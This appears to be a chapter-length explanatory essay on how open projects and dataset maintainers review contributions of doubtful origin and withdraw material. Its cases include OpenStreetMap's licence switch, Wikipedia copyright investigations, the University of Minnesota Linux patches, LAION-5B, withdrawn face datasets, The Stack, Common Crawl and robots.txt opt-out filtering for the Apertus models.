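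Exact agreement is still suspicious, since two people tracing a curve will rarely place their nodes at the same points. A constant shift is also suspicious, because someone who redraws a road will be off by different distances and in different directions along its length. No such test exists for a single tag such as "pizza", so the project had to trust people.

### The switch and the copies outside

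On 3 September 2012 the working group recommended going ahead, and the Foundation's board agreed two days later. On 12 September Fairhurst (2012), in *OpenStreetMap license change completes*, announced that data downloaded after nine that morning was under the Open Database License.

Many companies and websites keep their own copy of the map and update it with a regular feed of changes. During the deletions, the project moved this feed to a new address so that users had to decide whether to take in the gaps straight away or wait until volunteers had filled them. After the switch, the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *ODbL/License Transition/Guidance To Data Consumers* told them to start again from a fresh copy and not to mix data from before and after. Ready-made map images take a long time to redraw, so the guidance only required sites to replace them within a reasonable time and to delete an old one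 if somebody complained about it.

The last copy under the Creative Commons licence, deleted roads included, stayed online for download.

Contributors who did not accept the terms can still do so, but their deleted work is not restored. The Foundation considers restoring it legally possible but technically very difficult, and has no plans to try. Other people have since redrawn many of the same streets, and the old versions would conflict with the new ones.

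OpenStreetMap has kept using redaction for other purposes. Its *List of Redactions* includes imports from Korea made without permission, details copied from Google Street View, and personal data. In most of these cases, the mapper never had the right to contribute the material.

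## Reviewing old contributions whose origin is in doubt

When a contributor turns out to have been copying for years, a project has no list of the copied contributions, whereas OpenStreetMap could tell from its records which edits lacked permission. Suppose the footpath group notices that three of the 200 pages one walker wrote match a published guidebook. The site's records show which pages the walker wrote, but not which came from the guidebook, so someone has to check them all or remove them all.

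### Copied text on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has a standing procedure for reviewing contributions of doubtful origin, described on its page *Contributor copyright investigations*. An editor who notices a large-scale pattern of copying by one person files a request. An administrator or a clerk, one of the volunteers who run the process, then opens the case or declines it.

If the case goes ahead, volunteers review everything the person has contributed. They mark each listed edit with a tick if it was a copyright problem and a cross if it was not. A question mark means somebody has already deleted or completely rewritten the text, so checking the original edit is impossible or not worth the effort.

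When a contribution matches a web page, the reviewer has to work out which text came first, because many websites copy Wikipedia. Books and paywalled articles are even harder to check. The standard instructions, in *Contributor copyright investigations/Subpage*, bar anyone with a history of copyright problems, including the person under investigation, from judging edits. But they allow that person to help rewrite the text and encourage them to help others get offline and paywalled sources.

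The same instructions allow a faster method when checking is too slow. Once volunteers have shown that somebody has a history of extensive copying, they may assume without further evidence that all of that person's major contributions are violations, and remove them. Because volunteers are then judging the person instead of each contribution, they will sometimes remove text that the person really wrote.

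One of the largest cases concerns an account called Darius Dhlomo. The *Contributor copyright investigations/Darius Dhlomo* page repeats the presumption, but adds that volunteers should verify copying where possible to avoid collateral damage. A bot blanked the suspect articles, which numbered 10,000 according to the case's *How to help* page. That page also warns that anyone who restores a copied passage is as responsible for it as if they had written it.

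Because articles are blanked first, any that nobody checks stay blank, whereas normally their text would stay up. The warning to restorers also tends to keep text down, since a careful volunteer who can't find a source has little reason to risk restoring it.

These investigations take many hours from people who know how to trace where a text came from, and one prolific editor can create years of work for them. In May 2022 the process's main page displayed a request for help with a backlog.

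### The University of Minnesota patches

In April 2021 the developers of the Linux kernel considered an even broader presumption, covering everyone at the University of Minnesota. Two researchers there, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, had written a paper on "hypocrite commits", patches that appear to fix a small problem but introduce a security hole. To test whether reviewers would notice, they had sent a few to kernel developers in August 2020 under false names.

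On 6 April 2021, another Minnesota developer, Aditya Pakki, posted a faulty patch. As Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, Pakki said it came from a new tool for finding bugs automatically. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, did not believe this and assumed the experiment was still running.

On 21 April, Kroah-Hartman (2021) posted *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, a set of 190 reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) touching 204 files. Another 68 commits needed manual attention, some because developers had already reverted or corrected them. Kroah-Hartman planned to remove all the patches, check later which had been valid, and restore those.

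Other developers objected in the same email thread. Machek (2021) pointed out that the paper described only three bad-faith patches, which the researchers had sent from a Gmail account. Kozlowski (2021) quotes Doug Ledford, who called the 190 patches "collateral damage" and noted that the list missed the addresses behind the malicious ones. Selecting patches by university address therefore implicated many people who had done nothing wrong and would have missed the deliberate bugs. Gunthorpe (2021) feared that the mass revert would harm the kernel more than the experiment had.

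Roeck (2021) argued that no patch from the university could be trusted. Roeck cited an older commit by Lu that had introduced a bug, and assumed that Lu had introduced it deliberately. But bugs are weak evidence of malice, because honest developers often introduce them too.

Reviews of individual patches soon showed that reverting all of them would have reintroduced bugs. One patch freed a block of memory when a function in the kernel's tracing system failed partway through. Rostedt (2021), in *Revert "tracing"*, went through the code and showed that undoing the patch would bring back a memory leak. Iwai (2021), in *Revert "ALSA"*, confirmed that a fix to a sound driver was also correct, but did not mind losing it because the driver needed a more thorough repair anyway.

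Kroah-Hartman dropped the reverts of patches that reviewers found valid. By 29 April, according to an LWN article quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, 42 patches were still due for removal. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, published the full results on 5 May. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the count:

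| Result of the review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Faulty and still in need of repair | 39 |
| Faulty, but already fixed by a later commit | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

Four out of five commits were correct. Reverting everything would have removed about nine sound commits for each one that still needed repair.

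Even the faulty patches often addressed a real problem, so deleting them without a replacement would have brought it back. In *"Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review*, Kroah-Hartman (2021) paired 31 of the reverts with a correct fix for the same problem. Another seven reverts needed no replacement, including one that removed a check in a serial port driver for a situation that could never arise.

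Another of the seven had nothing wrong with its code but was submitted under a false name. It was one of the hypocrite commits, and it got in because the researchers had misunderstood how the driver worked, so their intended bug was not a bug. Reviewers judged the other commits by whether the code worked, but Kroah-Hartman removed this one because the kernel cannot knowingly accept anonymous contributions. He noted that no functionality was lost, since the patch only printed an error message.

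The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the experiment included four patches, one of them valid by accident, and that all four were stopped at review. Kroah-Hartman's revert shows that the valid patch had been merged. But the three patches with real bugs never entered the kernel, so the review of 435 commits found no successful sabotage.

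The review found 39 ordinary mistakes, but it took considerable effort. When submitting the repairs in *Char/misc driver fixes for 5.13-rc3*, Kroah-Hartman (2021) thanked more than 80 developers for their help. Most of the work took about three weeks. The kernel could manage this because it has many experts who know their own part of the code, and because 435 contributions is a small number compared with the 10,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers faced in a single case.

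Suspicion also harms the people suspected. Machek later pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021, and asked whether the kernel developers owed it an apology. Replying in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Cook (2021) defended the full review as due diligence but agreed that one of the announcements should have separated deliberate flaws, honest mistakes and valid fixes more clearly. Cook left Kroah-Hartman to decide whether to apologise.

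### Rules against AI-written contributions

Pakki's patch came from an automated tool, and projects now receive far more machine-written code and text. Several have banned such contributions, partly because of the unsettled copyright questions that also came up over chardet. These projects have often revised their rules, so the date of each version matters.

In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, forbade contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The ban covers Gentoo's own work, not the outside software it packages. In May 2024 the NetBSD operating system project began presuming code from a language model to be tainted, and its developers need written approval from the core team before they add any.

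The QEMU project, whose software imitates one kind of computer on another, adopted a policy in June 2025 of declining contributions believed to contain an AI model's output. Its contributors sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, and the project reasoned that nobody can confidently do so for such output while its copyright status is unclear.

As adopted, all three rules govern new contributions and none required a search of existing code, so in effect they exempt earlier work. That is practical, but it doesn't fit the reasons for the rules very well. If nobody could properly certify a model's output in 2025, the same doubt applies to code that someone generated with a model in 2023 and submitted without saying so.

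In August 2025, editors of English-language Wikipedia agreed that administrators could quickly delete a page if it had clear signs that a model had written it and nobody had checked it. Such signs include remarks addressed to the chatbot's user and references to works that do not exist. The test depends on the page's content rather than its age, so it can also apply to pages older than the rule.

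In March 2026 the editors banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, except for copy-editing one's own writing and for translation. Such a ban governs only later edits. Volunteers are left to find earlier machine-written text, and some have worked together on this since 2023. Machine-written text is harder to find than copied text because there is no original to compare it with.

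### What a detector would do to 100,000 old edits

Software that detects machine-written text could save a project some of this work, but it can also flag text that people wrote. In a hypothetical archive of 100,000 old edits, a model wrote 2,000 (2%) and people wrote the rest. A detector that catches 80% of the model's edits and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones would flag 1,600 machine-written edits and 4,900 human-written ones.

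| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 1,600 | 400 |
| Written by people | 4,900 | 93,100 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 |

The detector classifies most edits correctly, yet people wrote three quarters of the edits it flags. People wrote 49 times as many edits as the model did, so a small error rate on their edits produces more flags than a high detection rate on the model's.

If the project removes everything flagged, it will delete 4,900 honest edits along with 1,600 machine-written ones, and another 400 machine-written edits will stay in the archive. This is worthwhile only if machine-written text is much more harmful than honest text is useful.

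Reviewing the flagged edits one by one is slow but feasible. At ten minutes each, 6,500 edits take about 1,080 hours, or some 40 minutes for every machine-written edit found. Without the detector, reviewers would need nearly 16,700 hours to read the whole archive. Checking the 93,500 unflagged edits for the remaining 400 machine-written ones would take about 39 hours for each one found, and few projects would bother. The detector is therefore quite useful for deciding what to read first, but deleting edits just because it flagged them is dangerous, since only about one in four of those is machine-written.

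Removing all flagged edits without further checks looks much more reasonable when the project already has good evidence against the person who made them. Suppose somebody made 1,000 edits and a careful sample suggests that a model wrote 600 of them. The same detector would flag 480 of those and only 20 of the other 400, so just 4% of the 500 flagged edits would be false positives.

This is the best argument for Wikipedia's rule that volunteers may presume copying only after they have shown that a person did it extensively. The presumption is then far more likely to be right about that person's next edit. The kernel's plan skipped the step of first showing a pattern. Developers could tell very little from a university address about whether a patch was bad, and most of the patches were fine.

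Real detectors may also repeat the same mistake. A detector that reacts to a particular style, such as the formal English of someone who learned it as a second language, could wrongly flag most of that person's writing. A high share of flagged edits would then look like proof against an honest contributor. Reviewers have to judge the sample on other evidence, such as invented references or the contributor's own account of how they worked.

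The ten-minute estimate also assumes that a reviewer can tell who wrote an edit, which is often impossible from the text alone. A project concerned about quality can avoid the question, as the kernel's reviewers mostly did, by checking whether the contribution is correct. For an encyclopedia, that means checking whether the sources support the text. This doesn't help NetBSD or QEMU, whose concern is copyright, because correct code may still have come from a model. They would have to ask the contributor, who may not remember how they wrote a patch three years ago.

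## Withdrawing material from published datasets

The kernel developers could repair the faulty patches in the main copy of the kernel, but a group that withdraws material from a published dataset also has to reach the people who already have copies.

Suppose the footpath group had released its descriptions as one file before the guidebook's publisher complained. Even after the group deleted the 30 copied descriptions, they would remain in 200 downloaded copies, a university's mirror and a company's dataset that combines the file with walks from ten other countries. The company's customers may never have heard of the footpath group, so a notice on the group's website might not reach them.

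Deletion works differently if the dataset contains links to items rather than the items themselves. Suppose the group also publishes captions and web addresses for 1,000 photographs that walkers keep on their own sites. If a walker deletes a photograph, its link stops working, and people can no longer download it, even with an old copy of the list. But people who have already downloaded the photograph still have it, and its caption stays in every copy of the list. If the group removes the link instead, the photograph stays on the web.

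### LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of 5.85 billion links to images, with captions. The non-profit research group LAION collected the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and did not distribute the images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen among the image generators whose makers disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

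In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B linked to 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. LAION withdrew the dataset and another, LAION-400M, on 19 December, the day the report came out. LAION (2024) says that it also took down all the derivatives that it knew of and could reach, and posted a notice urging users to delete their copies or remove suspect links. It had learned of the findings from a journalist one day earlier, and complains that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months.

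LAION needed to find the illegal images without opening them. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short fingerprints calculated from files, for known abuse images. LAION had already calculated a hash for every image in its dataset in early 2023, to detect whether anyone had swapped the picture behind a link. It compared these hashes with 16.2 million from two of the organisations and a further list from Stanford. This produced 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 links that Stanford had found still working. The other 1,228 links were probably dead.

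LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, but that bound applies only to images that the organisations knew about by July 2024. LAION's hashes match only identical files, so they would miss an abuse image that someone had resized or that nobody had reported.

Publishing the 2,236 links as a removal list would have given readers a directory of abuse material. LAION avoided this in Re-LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.5 billion links released on 30 August 2024, by removing many other links along with them. One version leaves out 65 million links that automatic filters had flagged as suspicious, and a stricter version leaves out 176 million. Anyone with a dataset derived from the original can compare the old and new lists and delete whatever is missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which of the missing links are the 2,236, because even the milder version removes about 29,000 others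 for each of them. Those extra removals make up only about 1% of the dataset.

At least one later project, the large open image-caption dataset *MONET* (2026), has used the cleaned list. It kept images from the English part of LAION-5B only if they also appeared in the stricter Re-LAION version. This removed 1.29 million of about 121 million images. Nobody seems to have counted how many people with older copies have cleaned or deleted them. The withdrawal also did not change CommonPool, another huge image dataset, which overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both came from the same web archive.

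The clean-up did not change any existing model either. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted companies to stop distributing the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, stayed easily available on Hugging Face for eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset. The company Runway removed it the day before Re-LAION-5B came out, calling this the planned retirement of unmaintained research models. People who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

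### MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC

LAION published a replacement and told users how to clean their copies. Microsoft and Duke University did neither when they withdrew two datasets of people's images in 2019.

MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, which Microsoft gathered from the web to train face recognition. DukeMTMC consisted of video of people on Duke's campus, which researchers used to develop software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) describes how an investigation called MegaPixels found that some of Microsoft's "celebrities" were private individuals who had not consented. The investigation also led Duke to examine DukeMTMC and conclude that its creators had broken the university's rules on research with people.

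Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and left the challenge's web page unchanged. Duke's website for its dataset disappeared, but the lead author apologised in the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle. He explained in *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) that he had wanted to study how objects move in video and had never worked on facial recognition. Neither institution publicly asked people who had the data to stop using it. Less than two months after Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, somebody uploaded it to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents.

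Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton measured how often papers still used withdrawn datasets. A post by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, reports that 135 papers used DukeMTMC or a dataset derived from it after the withdrawal. At least 116 of them used a derived dataset, so blocking the original would have stopped few of them. In their 2021 study, the researchers checked a 20% sample of papers and found 54 from 2020 that used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives. The full totals for that year were therefore probably in the hundreds.

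The study found five available datasets that still contained images from MS-Celeb-1M and two with images from DukeMTMC. VentureBeat's *AI datasets are prone to mismanagement, study finds* also mentions 20 GitHub repositories that still hosted models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The researchers found none hosting models trained on DukeMTMC.

A later count looks more encouraging but is hard to interpret. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier finding of 21 GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and found only four in December 2022. But the search used the dataset's name, so it would miss projects that used the same pictures under another name.

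Those other names have lasted much longer than the original. MS1MV3 is a cleaned-up derivative of MS-Celeb-1M with more than five million pictures of 93,000 people. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) trained its models on it. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Neves, October 2026) examined MS1MV3 for duplicates and other defects and measured how fixing them affected training. This maintenance is useful, but it also makes a dataset built from withdrawn pictures more attractive to use.

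Reference works can add to the confusion. A table in *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) marks MS-Celeb-1M as unavailable and its derivative MS1MV2 as available. A researcher who checks only the MS1MV2 entry would see no sign of a problem. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) warns that the creators withdrew MS-Celeb-1M because people had not consented, but it also lists both derivatives as training datasets.

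Even deleting every copy and derivative might do little for the people in the pictures. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) compared MS1MV3 with WebFace42M, another set of faces from the web, and flagged 82,780 of about 93,400 people in MS1MV3 (89%) as appearing in both. The comparison relies on face-matching software, so some matches may be wrong. Still, the result suggests that someone who objects to being in a training set would have to pursue several unrelated publishers.

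### The Stack

The Stack is a dataset of source code from public GitHub repositories, built for training AI models that write programs. BigCode, a research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face, released it in 2022 with a procedure for removing code. Developers can look up their username on the website "Am I in The Stack?" and ask BigCode to leave their code out of future versions. BigCode has received more than 1,700 such requests through its public tracker.

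The changelog for BigCode's *The Stack* lists a cut-off date for the removal requests that each version takes into account. Version 1.1 covers requests up to 15 November 2022, version 1.2 those up to 9 February 2023, and version 1.3 those up to 29 July 2026. BigCode had promised an update every three months, but someone who asked in March 2023 to have their code removed from the first-generation dataset waited more than three years. In the meantime, BigCode published a second generation, The Stack v2, and removed some people's code from it.

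Version 1.3 also drops repositories whose owners are no longer on GitHub, even if they never sent a request. In this case, deleting something at its source eventually removes it from the dataset, but only from the newest version.

BigCode also tries to update copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who downloads The Stack has to supply an email address and agree to move to the "most recent usable version" when the maintainers announce one. Anyone who hosts a copy must impose the same terms on its users. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, reports that The Stack had been downloaded 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. The email addresses give BigCode a way to write to people who have the data, which Microsoft and Duke seem to have lacked.

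Under the terms, the maintainers will name the current usable version in the discussion thread *Latest version of The Stack*. The opening post, by lvwerra, explains the thread's purpose, but in December 2025 the thread still listed no version. A user who wanted to comply would have had to work out the current version from the changelog or wait for an email.

It is also unclear whether the duty to update covers models. In *Queries for the latest usable version*, the user kiyono asked whether developers must retrain models built on an old version if a new version makes it unusable. The thread shows no reply. In *Legal issue(s)*, arborelia complained that although BigCode had removed their code from version 2.1 of the second dataset, version 2.0.1 was still available and BigCode had trained its own model, StarCoder2, on it. Arborelia also rejected the whole procedure, arguing that copyright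 requires permission first and does not depend on authors opting out.

The only reply came from another user, who promised not to train their own models on arborelia's repository. Arborelia could not realistically get the same promise from everyone with a copy.

In July 2026 Hugging Face published a third, far larger generation. *The Stack v3* describes a full collection of more than 110 terabytes from 224 million repositories. The second generation contained only identifiers for files, and users had to fetch the contents separately. As with a list of links, a file that its host had removed would be missing from later downloads. Version 3 includes the contents, so users can start training as soon as the download finishes, but each download is a complete copy that later removals don't affect. An outside account has already posted a copy of the training set on Hugging Face.

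Before each new patch release of The Stack, Hugging Face removes the repositories of people who have opted out. Programmers often copy one another's files, so a developer's code may stay in the dataset under someone else's name. In the first version, about 40% of the permissively licensed files were duplicates or near-duplicates. Version 3 has the information needed to find such copies, because it gives each file an identifier calculated from its contents and lists every repository that contains it. To use this for removals, Hugging Face would have to decide whether to remove a file at one author's request when other repositories also contain it, some of which may hold it under a valid licence.

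### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, the web archive from which LAION took its links, collects several billion new pages each month. On 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that the archive contained millions of paywalled news articles. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Reisner named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that could train on them. He also accused the Common Crawl Foundation of misleading publishers who had asked it to remove their work.

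The foundation replied the same day. Its executive director, Skrenta, called the accusation of lying "untrue" and said the article misrepresented how the archive worked. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* also quotes his statement that the foundation "communicates honestly with publishers who contact us". But the foundation could have described its progress truthfully while much of the old material remained in the archive.

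In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the Associated Press and the New York Times, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' work and remove it from existing datasets. According to Search Engine Land, the group alleges that Common Crawl told some publishers it was complying, then later said that technical costs and delays had prevented full removal. Playwire's *Common Crawl Is an AI Training Pipeline* reports that some members of another trade group, the News/Media Alliance, had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier and their articles were still in the archive. Both groups represent publishers in the dispute, and Playwire sells services to publishers, so these accounts are partisan. But the archive is public, so it would be risky to falsely claim that a particular article is still in it.

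Common Crawl packs pages from many websites into large compressed files, and one newspaper's articles may be scattered across thousands of them. Removing those articles is technically difficult because it means rewriting each file and correcting the index that points to its contents. Leaving a site out of the next crawl, for example because it has blocked the crawler in its robots.txt file, is much easier but doesn't affect earlier crawls.

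Common Crawl publishes a registry of websites whose owners have sent it legal notices asking to be excluded, because many people who use the archive did not know about the notices. A developer with an old copy could use the registry to remove those sites before training. The News/Media Alliance objects that the registry comes with no instruction to do so, no prohibitions and no means of enforcement. Deleting every listed article from the archive would not remove the articles from datasets that others had already built from it, or change the models trained on those datasets.

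### Getting a removal to people with copies

Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard way to retire a dataset. Its maintainers would publish a report with these six parts:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and the risks of continued use
- a plan for restricting access, telling users and identifying affected derivatives
- a way to appeal
- a timetable
- rules on who may still see the data, for example as legal evidence
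- a check by conferences that new papers do not use it

The dataset would also have a permanent identifier, and a central directory would record its status. The proposal responds to how badly earlier withdrawals went. Of the six fully or partly withdrawn datasets the researchers examined, three had no explanation on their websites. Only the makers of Tiny Images, a collection with racist and misogynist labels, publicly asked users to delete their copies.

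The request to stop using Tiny Images was clear, yet Luccioni and colleagues found that the dataset was still circulating widely. A notice alone therefore seems weak, at least when users can get the data without reading it. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that two leading computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV, now caution against using retracted data. A conference check might have more force because researchers want their papers accepted. But if the rule doesn't mention derivatives, a paper that uses a derivative such as MS1MV3 may pass.

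The best recent measurements are of scientific papers, which have had a formal retraction system for much longer. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) searched peS2o, a public collection of research papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. About 12,200 were in the collection, and for 79% of those nothing in it mentioned the retraction, although the journals had published notices.

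Gracia also examined 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free database of research. The database correctly marked 392 of them as retracted, but other researchers had cited 212 of them at least a year after the retraction. Some of those citations could be critical of the papers, and one paper received more than a quarter of them. Even so, an almost entirely accurate central directory doesn't help much if people don't consult it.

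A label attached to the item itself may work better. Gracia showed five language models pairs of passages from EU laws, one with an official error and one with the correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each passage carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, and the label was in the question rather than in the training data. Still, the result suggests storing the warning in each item's record, so that anyone who copies the record also gets the warning.

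Identifiers for individual items have the strongest evidence behind them. LAION could find known abuse images among billions of links because it had already calculated their hashes, and the MONET team could apply the result two years later without repeating the search. A dataset that kept only captions could not have been searched this way. Hashes are less useful when people alter a file. OpenStreetMap's bot similarly missed roads that mappers had copied and shifted slightly.

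Numbered versions let users see what has changed, but they can also preserve what somebody wanted removed. Publishers tend to leave old versions online, as happened with version 2.0.1 of The Stack, because scientists need them to repeat experiments. Luccioni and colleagues would instead keep retired data under restricted access, so that scientists can check old results without the data being available to everyone. A public list of removals also has drawbacks. LAION had to disguise its list, and a list of people who had left a face dataset would draw attention to them.

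Someone also has to do the work for as long as people use the data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends that websites hosting datasets require a named contact, give every changed file a new version number and keep a permanent page for any withdrawal notice. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) would let government agencies or industry groups issue the notice if a dataset's makers have abandoned it. No trial has measured whether either proposal reduces use of the withdrawn data. The cases suggest that a dataset needs a maintainer, but that having one doesn't ensure prompt withdrawal. LAION took eight months to publish a clean version, under intense pressure because the material was illegal. BigCode took more than three years to update its first dataset, although it had maintainers, a procedure and a queue of requests.

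Of these tools, only terms that require users to update create an obligation for people who already have a copy. They are also the least tested, since nobody seems to have counted how many of The Stack's users replaced their old versions. BigCode could start counting by emailing its registered users and checking which version is listed in the documentation for new models. It would first have to say which version is current and whether a model trained on an old one counts as a copy.

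## Applying new opt-outs to old web data

AI developers usually train on many years of web crawls, so a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler today may still have ten years of pages in the training data. Developers can avoid using those pages by checking what each site currently allows before they train, and a Swiss project did this for an entire language model.

Most sites that refuse AI training do it in robots.txt, a short public text file. Site owners have used the format since 1994 to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which parts of a site they may fetch. Each entry names one crawler, or uses an asterisk for all of them, and lists the addresses it should leave alone. To refuse OpenAI's crawler, the footpath group would write `User-agent: GPTBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /`, where the slash stands for the whole site. Crawlers can ignore these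 requests.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, explain that Common Crawl obeys robots.txt only at the moment of crawling. If it copied the footpath pages in 2016, that copy doesn't change when the group adds those two lines in 2025. The group could not have named GPTBot in 2016, because OpenAI had no such crawler yet. Fan and colleagues traced the history of robots.txt on large sites that now refuse AI crawlers, and found OpenAI's crawler on the blocklists only from mid-2023.

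### How Apertus filtered twelve years of crawls

Apertus is a pair of open language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, built mainly by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how the team applied new opt-outs to old pages:

1. They ranked websites by how much text each contributes to two large collections drawn from Common Crawl, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages, and took the top million from each.
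2. They fetched each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025.
3. They looked for a block on any of 11 AI crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl itself, or on all crawlers.
4. They deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

The two lists overlapped and some sites had gone offline, so the team obtained fewer than two million files. The filter removed the following amounts of text, measured in tokens (word pieces):

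| Collection | Before | After | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 8% |
| FineWeb-2 (other languages) | 47 trillion | 45 trillion | 4% |

Outside English, most of the loss was in widely used European languages.

The filter is strict in that a single block was enough to remove a site from the training data of Apertus, a Swiss research model, even if the site had refused only the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. It is lenient in other respects. The team kept a site's pages if it could not get the site's robots.txt, and it did not check sites outside the two lists. Apertus therefore treated silence as permission, while OpenStreetMap had treated it as refusal.

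Treating a missing robots.txt file as permission is reasonable for a site that never had one, but less so for a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2023 and was still blocking them when it closed in 2024. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of many robots.txt files, which Fan and colleagues used for their history of blocking. A more careful filter could look up the last known file of every site that has disappeared.

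The filter also works on websites rather than texts, so it misses copies posted elsewhere. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. These documents made up 0.354% of the collection before filtering and 0.267% afterwards, so roughly three quarters of them remained. Many were articles that other sites had republished.

Apertus has a partial safeguard against this. The team excluded about one in 50 tokens from those the model was trained to predict, which makes it harder for the model to memorize a passage word for word.

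The team's code data was less up to date than its web data. Much of it came from StarCoderData, which derives from version 1.2 of The Stack, so it does not reflect any removal requests that BigCode received after 9 February 2023.

### What obeying opt-outs costs

Developers might be reluctant to filter this way if it makes their models worse. Fan and colleagues measured the effect by training pairs of otherwise identical models, one on all of FineWeb-Edu and the other on a version without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens.

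Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. The filtered model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% and the other model scored 52.2%. Winogrande questions have two possible answers, so 52.2% is little better than guessing. On the other nine tests, the filtered model was behind by an average of 0.3 points, a very small difference that could easily be due to chance.

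The filtered model did noticeably worse in two areas of a separate test of factual knowledge: facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and false statements written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model resist false claims.

Another test simulated every news publisher opting out by also removing the sites of 1,158 listed publishers, which cut a further 4% of the tokens. The average score was 42.6%, and the model did no worse on questions about current affairs. Republished articles and other sources probably made up for the missing pages. This is more reassuring for developers than for publishers, whose work may still contribute to the model through copies they do not control.

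For specialist knowledge, the researchers took a filtered model late in its training and gave it back some of the blocked sites. They did this separately for news, for mathematics and science, and for medicine, and compared each result with a model that finished its training on filtered data alone. Only the medical sites, such as WebMD and the JAMA Network of journals, made a fairly consistent difference:

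| Total training | Test | Filtered data only | With medical sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| 100 billion tokens | Health and science facts | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | PubMedQA | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | Health and science facts | 44.5% | 46.9% |

PubMedQA is a set of questions based on biomedical research papers. The gains after longer training look real but modest, since adding mathematics and science sites also raised the last score, to 45.6%. Medicine may also stand out simply because the blocked medical sites held more text, about 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science.

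Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to larger models. A model with 1.5 billion weights cannot store many rare facts, so removing a specialist publisher from its training data may make little difference. A much larger model could have learned those facts, so the removal might affect it more. Small models also can't show much about scientific reasoning, and the study's science test mainly checks recall.

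Apertus shows that a team can train a competitive open model with 70 billion weights on filtered data. Nobody trained a second Apertus with the blocked pages included, so we don't know how much the filter reduced its performance. The measurements also depend on how many sites had opted out by January 2025, and the loss could grow as more sites opt out.

### Whose choice an opt-out records

Often someone other than the site owner writes a website's robots.txt, such as the company that hosts the site or supplies its software. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites for opt-outs in October 2026 and tried to work out who had set each one. The share of sites opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of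 the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

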